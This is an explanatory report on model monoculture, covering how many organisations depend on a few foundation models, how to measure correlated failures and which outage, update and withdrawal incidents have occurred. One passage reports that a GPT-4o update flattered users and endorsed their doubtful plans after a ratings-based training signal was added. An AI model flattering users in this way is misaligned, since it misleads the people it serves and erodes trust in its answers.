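# Model monoculture and correlated failures across the users of a few AI models

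## Who depends on foundation models, and how the question arose

Model monoculture is the reliance of many organisations on the same AI model, or on a few models that behave alike. A fault in the shared model can harm all of those organisations and the people they serve at the same time. Farmers and computer-security specialists knew about this problem long before AI. It became a practical question for AI after 2022, when companies, hospitals and public agencies began to build services on a handful of very large models made by others.

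A foundation model is an AI model that a developer trains on a very broad body of data and that other organisations then adapt to many uses, most of which the developer never planned for. Familiar examples are OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. The EU's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model". Training produces a large set of numbers, called weights, which largely determine how the model responds to what a user sends it. Two organisations that run the same weights therefore share a component, even if they have built different systems around it.

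### From the chip to the job applicant

Organisations used to build entire machine-learning systems themselves. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, trace how that changed over two decades: firms first bought labelled data, then parts of the training, and after 2022 whole models. They regard this as a sign of health, since specialisation lowers costs and spares a business the expense of training a powerful model from scratch. The change also means that most AI products are now built by several organisations.

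*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) sketches a tool for sorting job applications. The tool puts a job description and a batch of CVs into a prepared instruction, sends this to a language model and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. If a software firm builds the tool on someone else's model and sells it to a retailer, the firm is the downstream provider and the retailer is the deployer. The applicant who misses the shortlist is the affected person, and will probably never learn that a language model was involved, let alone which one.

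The software firm relies on a model provider, which rents computers for training and running the model from a cloud company such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft Azure. The cloud company relies in turn on chip designers and manufacturers such as Nvidia and TSMC. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, prefer to call this a network, because money and data also flow in loops and one company often fills several roles. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) points out that a large technology firm can be model provider, downstream provider and deployer at once.

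Two retailers whose tools run on different models may still depend on the same infrastructure company. According to *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), nearly all AI deployments rely on such companies for computing, storage and networks. According to the same study, model providers bundle developer tools and special features with their models, which makes it harder for a software firm to leave.

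### Three ways to obtain a model

How the software firm gets hold of its model decides which of the provider's troubles become its own.

With hosted access, the weights stay on machines that the provider runs or rents. The firm's program sends text through an API (an interface for software rather than people) and pays by the token, a fragment of a word. An outage at the provider stops the tool for every customer, and a defect in the weights affects every customer's results. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an update to an upstream model can also break the products built on it or make them behave unexpectedly.

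That warning needs qualifying, because a developer that releases a new version usually goes on selling the old one under a dated name with unchanged weights, as Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) found from sales on a large marketplace for models in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*. A software firm that asks for the dated version keeps the same weights until the developer withdraws them, which happens after a median of sixteen months. Everyone still using that version then has to move at the same time. The retailer may have no say in any of this. In one of Schnurr's variants, the vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer one, and the accuracy of the screening shifts although the retailer has changed nothing. The arrangement also means that a repair can reach every customer as quickly as a fault.

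A fine-tuned model has had extra training on a customer's own data. Hopkins and colleagues give the example of a developer who builds an app to transcribe and summarise doctors' visits by training another company's language model further on records from two hospitals. Fine-tuning makes the customer less independent of the model provider than it may appear. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes it as joint production, in which the provider supplies both the base model and the computers for the extra training, and the fine-tuned model runs as an online service. Under that arrangement, the provider's outages still affect the customer.

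Many of the base model's defects also carry over to the models fine-tuned from it. Hopkins and colleagues compare the finished model to a blended soup rather than a set of Lego bricks, because nobody can separate out what each ingredient contributed. In their experiments, fairness choices in the base model changed the trade-off between accuracy and fairness in the fine-tuned model, even when the second developer used a different definition of fairness. They add that some upstream choices may be impossible to reverse downstream. But a later improvement to the base model does not improve a version that a firm fine-tuned earlier unless the firm repeats the fine-tuning.

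The remaining way to use a model is to download its weights, which Meta and many other developers allow, and run them on one's own machines. The developer's outages then do not affect the user, and the model changes only when the user changes it. But each copy has the same defects as the original, and the developer cannot correct copies that others have already downloaded. Teichmann describes release as the point at which the provider gives up direct control over use. Hugging Face, a public library of models, holds more than two million of them, and *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) compares how developers reuse them to how they reuse ready-made software packages. As with packages, a tampered model file may run hostile code when a program loads it. Many firms also pay a hosting company to run open weights for them, which exposes them to that company's outages.

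### Counting firms, money and traffic

No comprehensive public register shows how many organisations rely on the same few models, so researchers have had to improvise. Cen and colleagues began with 36 model providers, searched the web month by month, and used a language model to extract business relationships from over 13,000 news reports, press releases and other public documents. The resulting map links about 9,700 organisations. It omits private deals, and its coverage is thickest around the large providers where the search began. It can also show that a link exists without showing how much work depends on it.

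The best recent figures come from companies that see part of the market. Ramp, an American corporate-card and expenses company, counts how many of its business customers pay each AI company. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that 56.8% of these customers paid for AI from any company in October 2026, while 44.8% paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid Elon Musk's SpaceXAI.

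Those shares add up to far more than 56.8% because many firms buy from several providers. If 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI, and no more than 56.8% paid at least one of them, then at least 28.6% paid both, which is half of all the firms that paid for AI. In *Anthropic's breakout month*, Kharazian reported an earlier Ramp count that put the overlap at 16%, up from 8% the year before.

This eases the worry about monoculture somewhat, but how much depends on why firms pay two suppliers. Kharazian suggests that either different teams prefer different tools or firms are trying out a second supplier before settling on one. In both cases, the second subscription isn't necessarily a backup. If the engineers use one model and the sales team another, each team still relies on a single model. Okta, which sells log-in software, likewise found in data from over 20,000 organisations that most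 of its enterprise customers used more than one AI platform in June 2026. But two platforms can run on the same model. An organisation counts as using two if it pays a model provider and also pays a software firm whose product runs on that provider's model.

Ramp's customers are not representative of all firms either, so their spending can't establish what share of all businesses pay for AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) nonetheless presents the Ramp series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis now republishes, as showing that more than half of "all businesses" pay for AI. The post correctly notes that the series leave out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how heavily a firm uses what it buys. In these series, adoption was highest in the information sector, followed closely by finance and insurance, and lowest in hotels and restaurants.

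Spending on AI is more concentrated than a count of firms suggests. Kharazian estimates that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee per month on AI; among the top 1% of spenders, the median is $10,200. Engineering teams make up 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Revenue figures therefore mostly reflect companies that write software, and are a poor measure of how much hospitals or electricity grids depend on AI.

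Zhang and colleagues studied OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to hundreds of models through one interface. In the median week between February 2024 and October 2026, the ten best-selling model versions took 88% of paid revenue. The top ten kept changing, and a leading version typically lost half its share within twelve weeks, mostly to newer versions from rivals. The data do not cover large enterprises with negotiated contracts, which Zhang and colleagues expect to switch more slowly. The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%* gives a nearly identical number, but it measures the two companies' share of revenue among start-ups, which do not include Google and Microsoft.

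The ranking changes again when providers are compared by traffic. On the same OpenRouter marketplace, models with downloadable weights handled 69.1% of tokens in one week of mid-2026, according to the investor Tunguz (2026). Such models tend to be cheap, so they can handle most of the text while earning a much smaller share of the revenue. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, estimate that OpenRouter carries only about 2% of the world's tokens, out of a monthly total of 5 to 7 quadrillion. Google alone has disclosed 3.2 quadrillion a month. Taken at face value, that is between 46% and 64% of all traffic, yet Google is not among the three providers whose shares Kharazian reports.

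These numbers can't sensibly be combined, because they count different things (firms, dollars, tokens) in different populations, and one organisation can appear in all of them. There is good evidence that a few providers dominate paid use among American businesses, and that buyers on an open marketplace make similar choices. The evidence is much weaker on how many consequential decisions depend on one model version at the same moment, which matters most for a shared failure. A hospital that spends modestly on AI could have more at stake if a model fails than a start-up that spends heavily.

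### From potato fields to algorithms

The word monoculture comes from farming, where it means growing one crop in a field at a time. In a stricter form, farmers plant a single variety across a whole region, so the plants are almost genetically identical. Uniform plants need uniform care, which cuts costs and often raises yields. But a disease to which the variety has no resistance can destroy the entire crop. In Ireland in the 1840s, much of the rural population lived on one kind of potato, the lumper, and the arrival of potato blight led to the Great Famine.

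Computer security specialists adopted the comparison. The Morris worm, an early self-spreading program released on the internet in 1988, could attack only certain kinds of machine. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote the following year that it had infected a couple of thousand of some fifty thousand computers, and that the rest had escaped because of the variety of systems in use. By 2003 office computers were much less varied. Daniel Geer and six other security specialists argued that year, in *CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly*, that the dominance of Microsoft Windows had become a security problem because an attack that worked on one machine would work on nearly all of them. Each buyer had chosen sensibly, for compatibility and price, but together their choices had created a danger that none of them intended. However, a product with very many users is cheaper, and its users tend to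 find its bugs sooner.

Researchers who applied the idea of monoculture to algorithms dropped the requirement that harm spread from one victim to the next, as blight and computer worms do. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan modelled two firms that choose between a shared ranking algorithm and their own separate judgement of applicants. They proved that, even without a malfunction or an attack, both firms can prefer the algorithm because it is more accurate and still make worse hires between them than if neither had used it.

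A group at Stanford then examined the effect on the people being assessed. If many employers' tools share a model or a dataset, they might all reject the same applicant, a pattern the group called outcome homogenisation. Kathleen Creel, a philosopher who works on the subject, said in Stanford HAI's *When AI Systems Systemically Fail* (2023) that the companies selling such software may not know that every rival product also fails the people their own product fails. The researchers could not find out where the commercial systems they studied were in use.

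The retailer in the earlier example is in no better position. It can check its screening tool against its own applicants and find an acceptable error rate, but it cannot tell from its records whether other employers turned down the same person or whether their tools run on the same weights. Hopkins and colleagues observe that a firm in the chain usually knows its direct suppliers and not much beyond them. This raises the questions of whether shared models create a danger that no single deployer can see, and whether the law covers that danger. The EU's AI Act places duties on the providers of models with "systemic risk", but it is far from clear that the Act uses the term as a bank supervisor would.

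## What monoculture and correlated failure mean

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defined algorithmic monoculture as a state in which "many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". That definition covers retailers whose screening tools run on the same weights, but not retailers whose tools run on different fine-tuned versions of one base model, even though a defect in the base model could easily reach all of them. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) therefore widened the term to include systems built in similar ways, for instance from the same training data. Recent work such as *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) still starts from these two papers.

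Neither definition covers models that behave alike but have no known shared components. Such models can also fail together, so it helps to distinguish three grades of monoculture: the same model, shared components, and similar behaviour without known shared components.

### Three grades of monoculture

Deployers that run the same model share the defects in its weights and, if they use the provider's API, the API's outages. If an odd phrase in a CV makes the model rank an applicant too low, it will tend to do so at every retailer that uses the model, unless a retailer's own instructions happen to prevent it.

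How models can fail together depends on which components they share. Two models trained on the same faulty medical records may learn the same mistake, but the shared records would not cause them to go offline together. A shared cloud data centre can take two unrelated models offline at once, without making them give the same wrong answer. Reliability engineers, who study how machines break down, call such shared features coupling factors. These include design, hardware, installation, maintenance and physical surroundings, and the engineers group machines by them before calculating any risk.

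Bommasani and colleagues proposed that systems with shared components will fail the same people more often. Their experiments supported this for shared training data but gave mixed results for a shared base model. A shared component is therefore a reason to look for joint failures, but it doesn't prove that they will occur.

The loosest grade is similar behaviour without a known shared part. Jo (2026) notes in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that separately trained models often give strikingly similar responses in text, images and decisions. Their developers may have used overlapping data without saying so, in which case the models do share a component. Or the questions may just be hard, which is why Jo argues that any finding of excess similarity depends on a prior choice about how independent models would behave. A deployer will find this grade the hardest to detect because no contract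 or list of suppliers would reveal it.

### Concentration, single points of failure and shared rejection

Market concentration is the share of sales that the largest sellers hold. A market can be concentrated without a monoculture if one dominant provider sells several models that it trained separately and that make different mistakes. A monoculture can also exist without concentration. If two hundred small software firms each held half a per cent of the market, but all of them had fine-tuned the same free base model, a competition authority would see a healthy market even though one defect in the base model could affect every customer.

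A single point of failure is a part whose breakdown stops a whole system because nothing can take over from it. A bank that relies on a model nobody else uses, and has no backup, has a single point of failure but is not in a monoculture. A hundred hospitals that have each downloaded the same weights and run them on their own computers are in a monoculture. No one machine can stop all of them, but every copy of the model has the same defects.

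Outcome homogenisation concerns the people on the receiving end, who get the same bad outcome from every decision-maker they turn to. Bommasani and colleagues measure it as a ratio:

homogenisation = observed share of people who fail everywhere / share expected by chance

The share expected by chance is the product of the decision-makers' separate failure rates. If three employers each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, all three would reject one applicant in a thousand by chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the true number is twenty in a thousand, the ratio of actual to expected is 20. If the employers all use the same tool with the same criteria, they all reject the same hundred in a thousand, and the ratio is 100. A ratio of 1 means shared rejections are no more common than expected by chance.

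The more errors systems make, the more people they will all fail, even if the errors are unrelated. Bommasani and colleagues chose a ratio to separate this effect from a tendency to fail the same people. The ratio doesn't measure the amount of harm, however. If the three employers' identical tool wrongly rejected only 1% of applicants, far fewer people would suffer, but the ratio would rise to 10,000.

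Outcome homogenisation can occur without a monoculture, for example when human hiring managers share the same prejudice. A monoculture also doesn't always increase it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives an example in which two firms, each with one job to fill, use the same ranking of three candidates. The firm that moves first hires the top candidate, and the other hires the runner-up. One candidate is left without a job, as would also happen under polyculture, the paper's term for different decision-makers using different algorithms. Because the number of jobs is fixed, a shared ranking can change which candidates are left out but not how many.

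That result depends on the number of places being fixed. If each firm instead accepts everyone above a certain score, a shared score produces more shared rejection. Hedden and Raghavan accept this, but reply that in hiring, the setup amounts to assuming that polyculture creates extra jobs. Their reply is weaker for decisions where the number of acceptances is not fixed. For example, a fraud filter that wrongly blocks a customer's card does not free a place for someone else.

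### Correlated failure, common cause and contagion

These terms describe either how organisations depend on a model or what happens to the people they assess. Correlated failure means that the organisations' own failures coincide more often than they would if each failed independently. An outage that stops an AI service at fifty hospitals on one afternoon is a correlated failure, but it is not outcome homogenisation if each hospital was treating different patients.

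For two deployers with the same chance p of failing, the correlation is:

correlation = (chance that both fail − p²) / (p − p²)

If two deployers each fail with probability p, independently of each other, both fail with probability p² and the correlation between their failures is 0. If neither ever fails without the other, the correlation is 1. The correlation also depends on the period used to count failures. A shared defect may cause one retailer to fail in March and another in October, when each receives the kind of CV that triggers it. Those failures coincide when counted by year but not by day.

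Failures can coincide through a common cause, where one event or defect makes several systems fail directly, or through contagion, where a failure spreads from one organisation to the next. Suppose a faulty model update makes the triage software at forty hospitals misjudge urgent cases. These failures have a common cause, since each hospital would have had the trouble even if the other thirty-nine had been closed. One of the forty then shuts its emergency department, and the diverted ambulances overwhelm a neighbouring hospital that uses a different model. The neighbour's failure is due to contagion, because it would have been fine if the first hospital had stayed open.

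The two mechanisms need different remedies. Spare capacity at the neighbouring hospital would help it handle the ambulances but would not protect any hospital from the faulty update. A different triage model would protect one of the forty from the update, but the neighbour already had a different model and failed anyway. Computer worms combine both mechanisms. The Morris worm, for example, spread from machine to machine but could infect only those with the flaws it exploited.

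### A hundred deployers

A hypothetical example helps show the effect of a common cause. If 100 deployers each have a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year, on average one of them fails each year.

If the failures are independent, large clusters practically never occur. The chance that ten particular deployers fail and the other ninety don't is 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten deployers from a hundred, so the chance of exactly ten failures is roughly seven in 100 million. Adding the smaller chances of eleven or more failures brings the total to about one in 13 million.

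Now suppose that half of each deployer's risk comes from a single event that hits all of them, such as a serious defect in a model they share. The event has a 0.5% chance of happening each year, and each deployer has roughly another 0.5% chance of failing on its own. Each deployer's total risk is still about 1% a year, and the expected number of failures is still about one. But the chance that all 100 fail together is now about 0.5% a year, or once in 200 years. Ten or more failures in a year are about 65,000 times as likely as before.

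Years without any failure are also more common with the common event, at 60% compared with 37% when failures are independent. Someone who watched these deployers for a decade could well conclude that the shared model had made them safer.

This calculation comes from reliability engineering. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, describes it in a handbook for risk analysts as the beta-factor model. Beta is the share of a component's failure probability that comes from common causes, so that

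total probability = (1 − beta) × total probability + beta × total probability

where the first term on the right covers failures that a component has on its own and the second covers failures of the whole group. In the example, the total probability is 1% and beta is one half.

A beta of one half is high. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (Lagos and Ávila, 2026) gives typical betas of 1% to 10% for well-designed backup equipment, and larger ones when components share their design, surroundings or maintenance. Engineers achieve the low values by deliberately keeping backup equipment separate. A hundred firms that each picked a popular model made no such effort, so there is little reason to expect a low beta for them, though one half remains an assumption. Even at a beta of 5%, all 100 deployers would fail together about once in 2,000 years, which would never happen in practice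 if their failures were independent.

The beta-factor model also assumes that a common cause disables every component or none. Real defects often affect only some. For example, a fault in how a model handles Finnish will barely affect a deployer that works in English. Alpha factors, which the NRC's reactor models use, can represent such cases. Each alpha factor is the share of failure events in which a given number of components failed, from one up to the whole group. If a group of three pumps has had 100 failure events, of which 95 disabled one pump, three disabled two and two disabled all three, the alpha factors are 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02.

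According to the handbook, alpha factors are widely used because analysts can calculate them directly from a log of past events. But analysts must also know which components belonged to the group, which is hard to determine for foundation models without a public register. The handbook suggests the cruder beta factor when information is scarce, as it is here.

### The effective number

A bank that consults ten different models gains less than it may hope if the ten tend to make the same mistakes. The effective number expresses how much diversification is really there, as the number of fully independent systems that would provide the same amount:

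effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)

N is the number of systems, and the correlation is the average over all pairs. The formula comes from survey statistics, and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, credits it to a 1965 work by Kish. People on one street tend to give similar answers, so interviewing a hundred neighbours yields less information than interviewing a hundred strangers. The average of N independent errors has 1/N of the variance (a measure of scatter) of a single error. If the errors are correlated, that fraction is (1 + (N − 1) × correlation)/N. The effective number is how many independent errors would have an average with the same variance.

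For ten systems the formula gives:

- at a correlation of 0, 10 / 1 = 10
- at a correlation of 0.4, 10 / 4.6 = about 2.2
- at a correlation of 0.7, 10 / 7.3 = about 1.4

Adding more systems of the same kind hardly helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1 divided by the correlation. At a correlation of 0.4 the limit is 2.5, so going from ten systems to a hundred would raise the effective number only from 2.2 to just under 2.5. Kohli measured a correlation close to that, 0.39, among nine language models that judged short texts. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.21 in a set of ten judges built from five smaller models, which gives an effective number of about 3.5.

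Hossain and colleagues warn that this figure does not predict how often a majority vote will be right, and that 3.5 judges could not simply replace the ten. The formula also uses an average, which can hide errors concentrated in a small group of judges. When Hossain and colleagues examined such errors, they found that the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

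A more serious limitation for large groups is that the same average correlation can go with very different numbers of simultaneous failures. Lagos and Ávila compared several models of joint failure in networks of 30 components, all set so that any two components depended on each other equally strongly. With beta at one half, the average number of components that broke down at the first failure ranged from about two to fifteen, depending on the model.

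Suppose, for example, that the hundred deployers fail only when a shared event occurs. The event has a 2% chance of occurring each year, and when it does, each deployer has a 50% chance of failing, perhaps because only some of them use the feature that breaks. Each deployer's annual risk is again 1%.

| | Independent failures | Half the risk from an event that hits all | All the risk from an event that hits each with even odds |
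|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a year | 1 | about 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year without failures | 37% | 60% | 98% |
| Chance of ten or more failures | 1 in 13 million | 0.5% | 2% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | practically zero | 0.5% | practically zero |
| Correlation | 0 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |
| Effective number | 100 | about 2 | about 2 |

The last two columns have the same effective number, but in one case everybody fails once in 200 years, and in the other about half of them fail once in 50 years, leaving the other half to take over their work. Emergency planners would want to know which case they face, and they can't learn that from the effective number.

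### When correlation does extra harm

In the hundred-deployer example, correlation left the expected number of failures at about one a year. Correlation never changes the expected number, because that number is the sum of the individual chances of failure. If each failure does a fixed amount of harm, the expected harm doesn't change either. Correlation raises expected harm only when harm grows faster than the number of failures, so that a hundred failures in one year are worse than a hundred spread over a century.

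How much worse correlated failures are depends on how steeply harm rises with the number of deployers that fail in a year. If harm grows with the square of that number, ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one. Expected harm in the example then rises from about 2 units a year with independent failures to about 51 with the event that hits everyone. The event that gives each deployer a 50% chance of failing produces almost the same figure, because the expected square depends only on how often each deployer fails and how often each pair fails in the same year. But if harm begins only when more than sixty deployers fail in the same year, expected harm is about fourteen times as high with the event that hits everyone as with the other event.

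Harm often grows in this way when the failed services were substitutes for each other. For example, a region might have two emergency departments, each closed on 1% of days. If the closures are independent, both departments are closed on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the closures have a correlation of 0.5, both are closed on almost two days a year. Each department is closed as often as before, but patients now regularly have nowhere to go. Outcome homogenisation can be so damaging to job applicants for the same reason, since employers are substitutes for them. An applicant wrongly rejected by all ten employers they apply to has no income, whereas a single wrongful rejection is only a nuisance.

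Limited repair capacity has a similar effect. Suppose specialists can restore ten deployers a week. A deployer that fails alone is back within a week, so a hundred separate failures cause at most a hundred weeks of lost service. If all hundred fail at once, the last ten wait ten weeks, and the total lost service can be as much as 550 weeks. But if the fault is in a hosted model that the provider can correct once for all its customers, a hundred joint failures may take less work to repair than a hundred separate ones.

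*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* describes the same condition in finance. In that paper, the best way for each bank to spread its assets conflicts with the best way for the system "if greater weight is given to avoiding multiple bank failures".

Many uses of AI don't meet the condition. Suppose a hundred small online shops use the same model to write product descriptions, and each spends €1,000 on staff time to fix its pages when the model fails. No shop's customers depend on another shop's descriptions, and temporary staff are easy to find. Each owner faces a 1% chance per year of losing €1,000, and expected losses across all the shops are €1,000 a year, whether or not the failures have a common cause. An owner therefore has no reason to care whether the other shops have losses at the same time.

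The difference would matter a great deal to an insurer that covered all hundred shops. If the shops failed independently, €4,000 in reserve would cover every claim in more than 99 years out of 100. If a single event hits them all, the insurer needs €100,000 for the one year in 200 when every shop claims. If it doesn't have the money, its other customers may suffer too.

Correlation can even reduce harm. Suppose a hundred firms each hold a copy of the same secret file, and a failure at any one of them makes it public. The first leak does all the damage. Independent failures would expose the file in 63% of years, while the event that hits everyone would lower that to 40%. For these firms, replacing the shared model with a hundred different ones that are no safer would make a leak more likely.

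## How one model's fault reaches many deployers

An insurer that covers a hundred customers of the same model needs to know what could make them all claim at once. In *The AI resilience challenge*, which appeared on 23 November 2026, Zurich Insurance Group and the University of St. Gallen identified two mechanisms. *Zurich warns separate AI systems can fail together* (Cueto, 2026) explains the first, concentration, as many organisations depending on one provider, model or piece of infrastructure, so that a single disruption can reach them all. The second, correlation, means that separate systems rest on similar data, designs or decision rules and go wrong in similar ways, even without a common supplier. Zurich uses the word "correlation" only for this similar behaviour, although both mechanisms make failures coincide.

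The researchers interviewed 50 experts, 36 of them executives at the insurer Zurich. Business Quarter's *Shared AI weaknesses threaten business resilience* (2026) points out that they did not measure how often such failures happen or what they cost. They sorted AI risks into four zones: limited, well-understood losses; failures with a clear cause that hit many companies; errors whose cause and legal responsibility are unclear; and systemic losses that nobody can estimate in advance. The scheme is sensible, but it rests largely on the judgement of people who work for one insurer.

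Incidents from 2025 and 2026 illustrate how a fault can reach many deployers through an outage, an update, the withdrawal of a model, an error the model repeats everywhere, a security weakness, or an undesirable tendency in the model.

### Outages

When a hosted model goes down, the deployer's software receives an error message or no reply. Staff notice within minutes. Better instructions to the model and checks on the data don't help, because there is no output to improve or check. People can take over the work if enough of them still know how to do it.

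The fault is often in the infrastructure that a model runs on. On 20 October 2025, a software fault at Amazon Web Services erased the internet address of a database on which many other services depend. The disruption lasted about fourteen and a half hours, by Amazon's account. It took down banks, games, messaging apps and the AI search engine Perplexity, although none of the AI models involved had a defect. Ookla, which runs the outage tracker Downdetector, counted more than 17 million problem reports.

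On 18 November 2025 an oversized configuration file crashed software at Cloudflare, a company that filters and speeds up traffic for a large share of the world's websites. Most traffic flowed again after about three hours, and full recovery took nearly six. The services users couldn't reach included ChatGPT and Claude. An office that used Claude's website as a backup for ChatGPT's could have lost both, even though the two models came from different providers and were trained separately.

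A repair can also cause a new failure. OpenAI (2026) reported that botched network maintenance at one of its infrastructure suppliers disrupted ChatGPT, the API and the coding tool Codex on 23 July 2026. Service began to recover after three and a half hours. The supplier's automatic defences against malicious traffic then set off another wave of disruption, and the whole incident lasted six hours and 42 minutes. OpenAI (2026) blamed its own incompatible configuration update for two interruptions two days later, which lasted 51 and 34 minutes.

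When a model fails, switching to another from the same provider may not help. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic reported errors across Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and other models, according to IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026). Anthropic deployed a fix within 18 minutes, and service looked normal an hour after that. These models have different weights, so the fault was evidently in something else they shared.

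Claude, Grok and ChatGPT all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that Anthropic cited an infrastructure issue, OpenAI a routing error, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Grok's outage was the longest, at three hours and 37 minutes, according to the incident record quoted in eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages*. Early suggestions that a cloud or networking company was at fault "fell flat", according to ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on*. SpaceXAI did apologise to "impacted compute partners", companies that use its machines, so a partial link is conceivable, though nobody has confirmed one.

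The evidence doesn't settle whether the outages of 3 September coincided by chance. If each of the three services had one two-hour incident a week, at random times, all three would be down together about once in 45 years. But incidents don't happen at random times. If they all fell in the fifty busiest hours of the week, when traffic is heaviest and engineers are making changes, all three would overlap about once in four years. The outages of 3 September began on a Thursday morning in America. One outage can also cause another without any shared supplier, which is called contagion, because users who lose one chatbot try the next and may overload it. That explanation doesn't fit OpenAI's stated cause very well.

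The number of people such outages affect is hard to estimate. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 American complaints about ChatGPT that day, but the count depends on who complains. A company whose product stops working for ten thousand customers may file one complaint or none.

### Updates that change behaviour

An update can change a model's behaviour without disrupting the service. It reaches everyone using a hosted model as fast as the provider rolls it out, and people may take days or weeks to notice that something is wrong.

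On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished installing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubtful plans and beliefs. OpenAI's later account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, says the company had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. The model did well in automated tests, and a trial group of users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The company began to restore the old version on 28 April, which took about a day. ChatGPT had some 500 million weekly users at the time, but OpenAI did not say how many of them encountered the problem.

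This was mainly a failure of a consumer product. Software firms that had requested a dated version of GPT-4o through the API kept the old behaviour. But a dated version gives only partial protection, because the provider can still change the systems that run the weights.

In August and September 2025, three separate bugs made Claude's answers worse without any change to the model's weights. One sent some requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for a different purpose. According to the company's post-mortem, this bug affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 when it appeared on 5 August and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of Claude Code users in that period had at least one message misdirected. Another bug occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Engineers took weeks to identify the causes after users began complaining, partly because the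 bugs overlapped and produced contradictory symptoms.

A deployer who puts the same hundred test questions to the model every morning and compares the answers can catch abrupt changes but is likely to miss faint ones. In this case, at a rate of 0.8%, fewer than one of those questions would have been misdirected on a typical day, and not every misdirected question gets a bad answer. In the worst hour, sixteen would have been misdirected, which a deployer would probably notice. Human reviewers can stop individual bad answers, but a reviewer who sees one odd answer will usually attribute it to the model's ordinary unreliability. The provider sees all the traffic, so it is much better placed to find the pattern if it looks for one.

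Zurich's study illustrates shared technology with an older case, the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disabled about 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024. As Cueto notes, AI was not involved. The case is useful mostly as a comparison for repairs. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to restore many machines by hand, which took days. Users of a hosted model would not have to make such repairs themselves, but organisations that had downloaded faulty weights would.

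### Withdrawal of a model

A model can also be deliberately withdrawn or blocked. Deployers have months to prepare for a planned retirement, but it is dangerous when a provider, regulator or government acts at short notice.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models because of reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, which makes a programming tool. Windsurf's chief executive said he had received less than five days' notice. The company found some replacement capacity elsewhere, and its users could connect their own Anthropic accounts. Although the cut applied to only one provider, it affected all of that provider's customers, and nobody could have predicted it by testing Claude.

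Regulators have less control over model weights that are already public. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The company's model weights remained free to download, and an Italian firm that ran them on its own computers could continue to use them.

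The largest case is the American government's break with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for departments such as the Pentagon to phase it out. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California suspended these measures in late March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. By then several departments had moved away from Anthropic. Reuters reported that the State Department switched its internal chatbot to an OpenAI model within days.

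That switch suggests that an office chatbot is fairly easy to replace. A system that an agency has fine-tuned, tested and written procedures around is another matter, and six months may be tight for it. The order also shows how a common cause can pick out one class of deployer. Claude worked as before for banks and hospitals, while agencies that had nothing in common except their employer lost it together. A deployer's prompts and data checks have no bearing on any of this. What counts is whether it has already tried its work on another model. (The European Union's AI Act also allows for orders to withdraw a model, which later sections examine.)

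### Errors that every copy repeats

The routes described so far all involve an event. A model may also be wrong in the same way everywhere it runs, for as long as it is in use, while every answer looks normal.

A single deployer often has too few cases to notice a model's fault. Suppose a screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of applicants in general but 14% of those whose CVs mention a career break. A retailer with fifty such applicants a year would expect seven wrongful rejections instead of five. Chance alone moves that number up or down by about two in a typical year, so the retailer couldn't tell whether the tool was at fault. Two hundred such retailers using the same tool would together expect 1,400 wrongful rejections instead of 1,000, and chance would typically move that total by only about 30. Pooling their figures would make the fault clear, but nobody does this. Each retailer would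 also have to know which rejections were wrongful, and it seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

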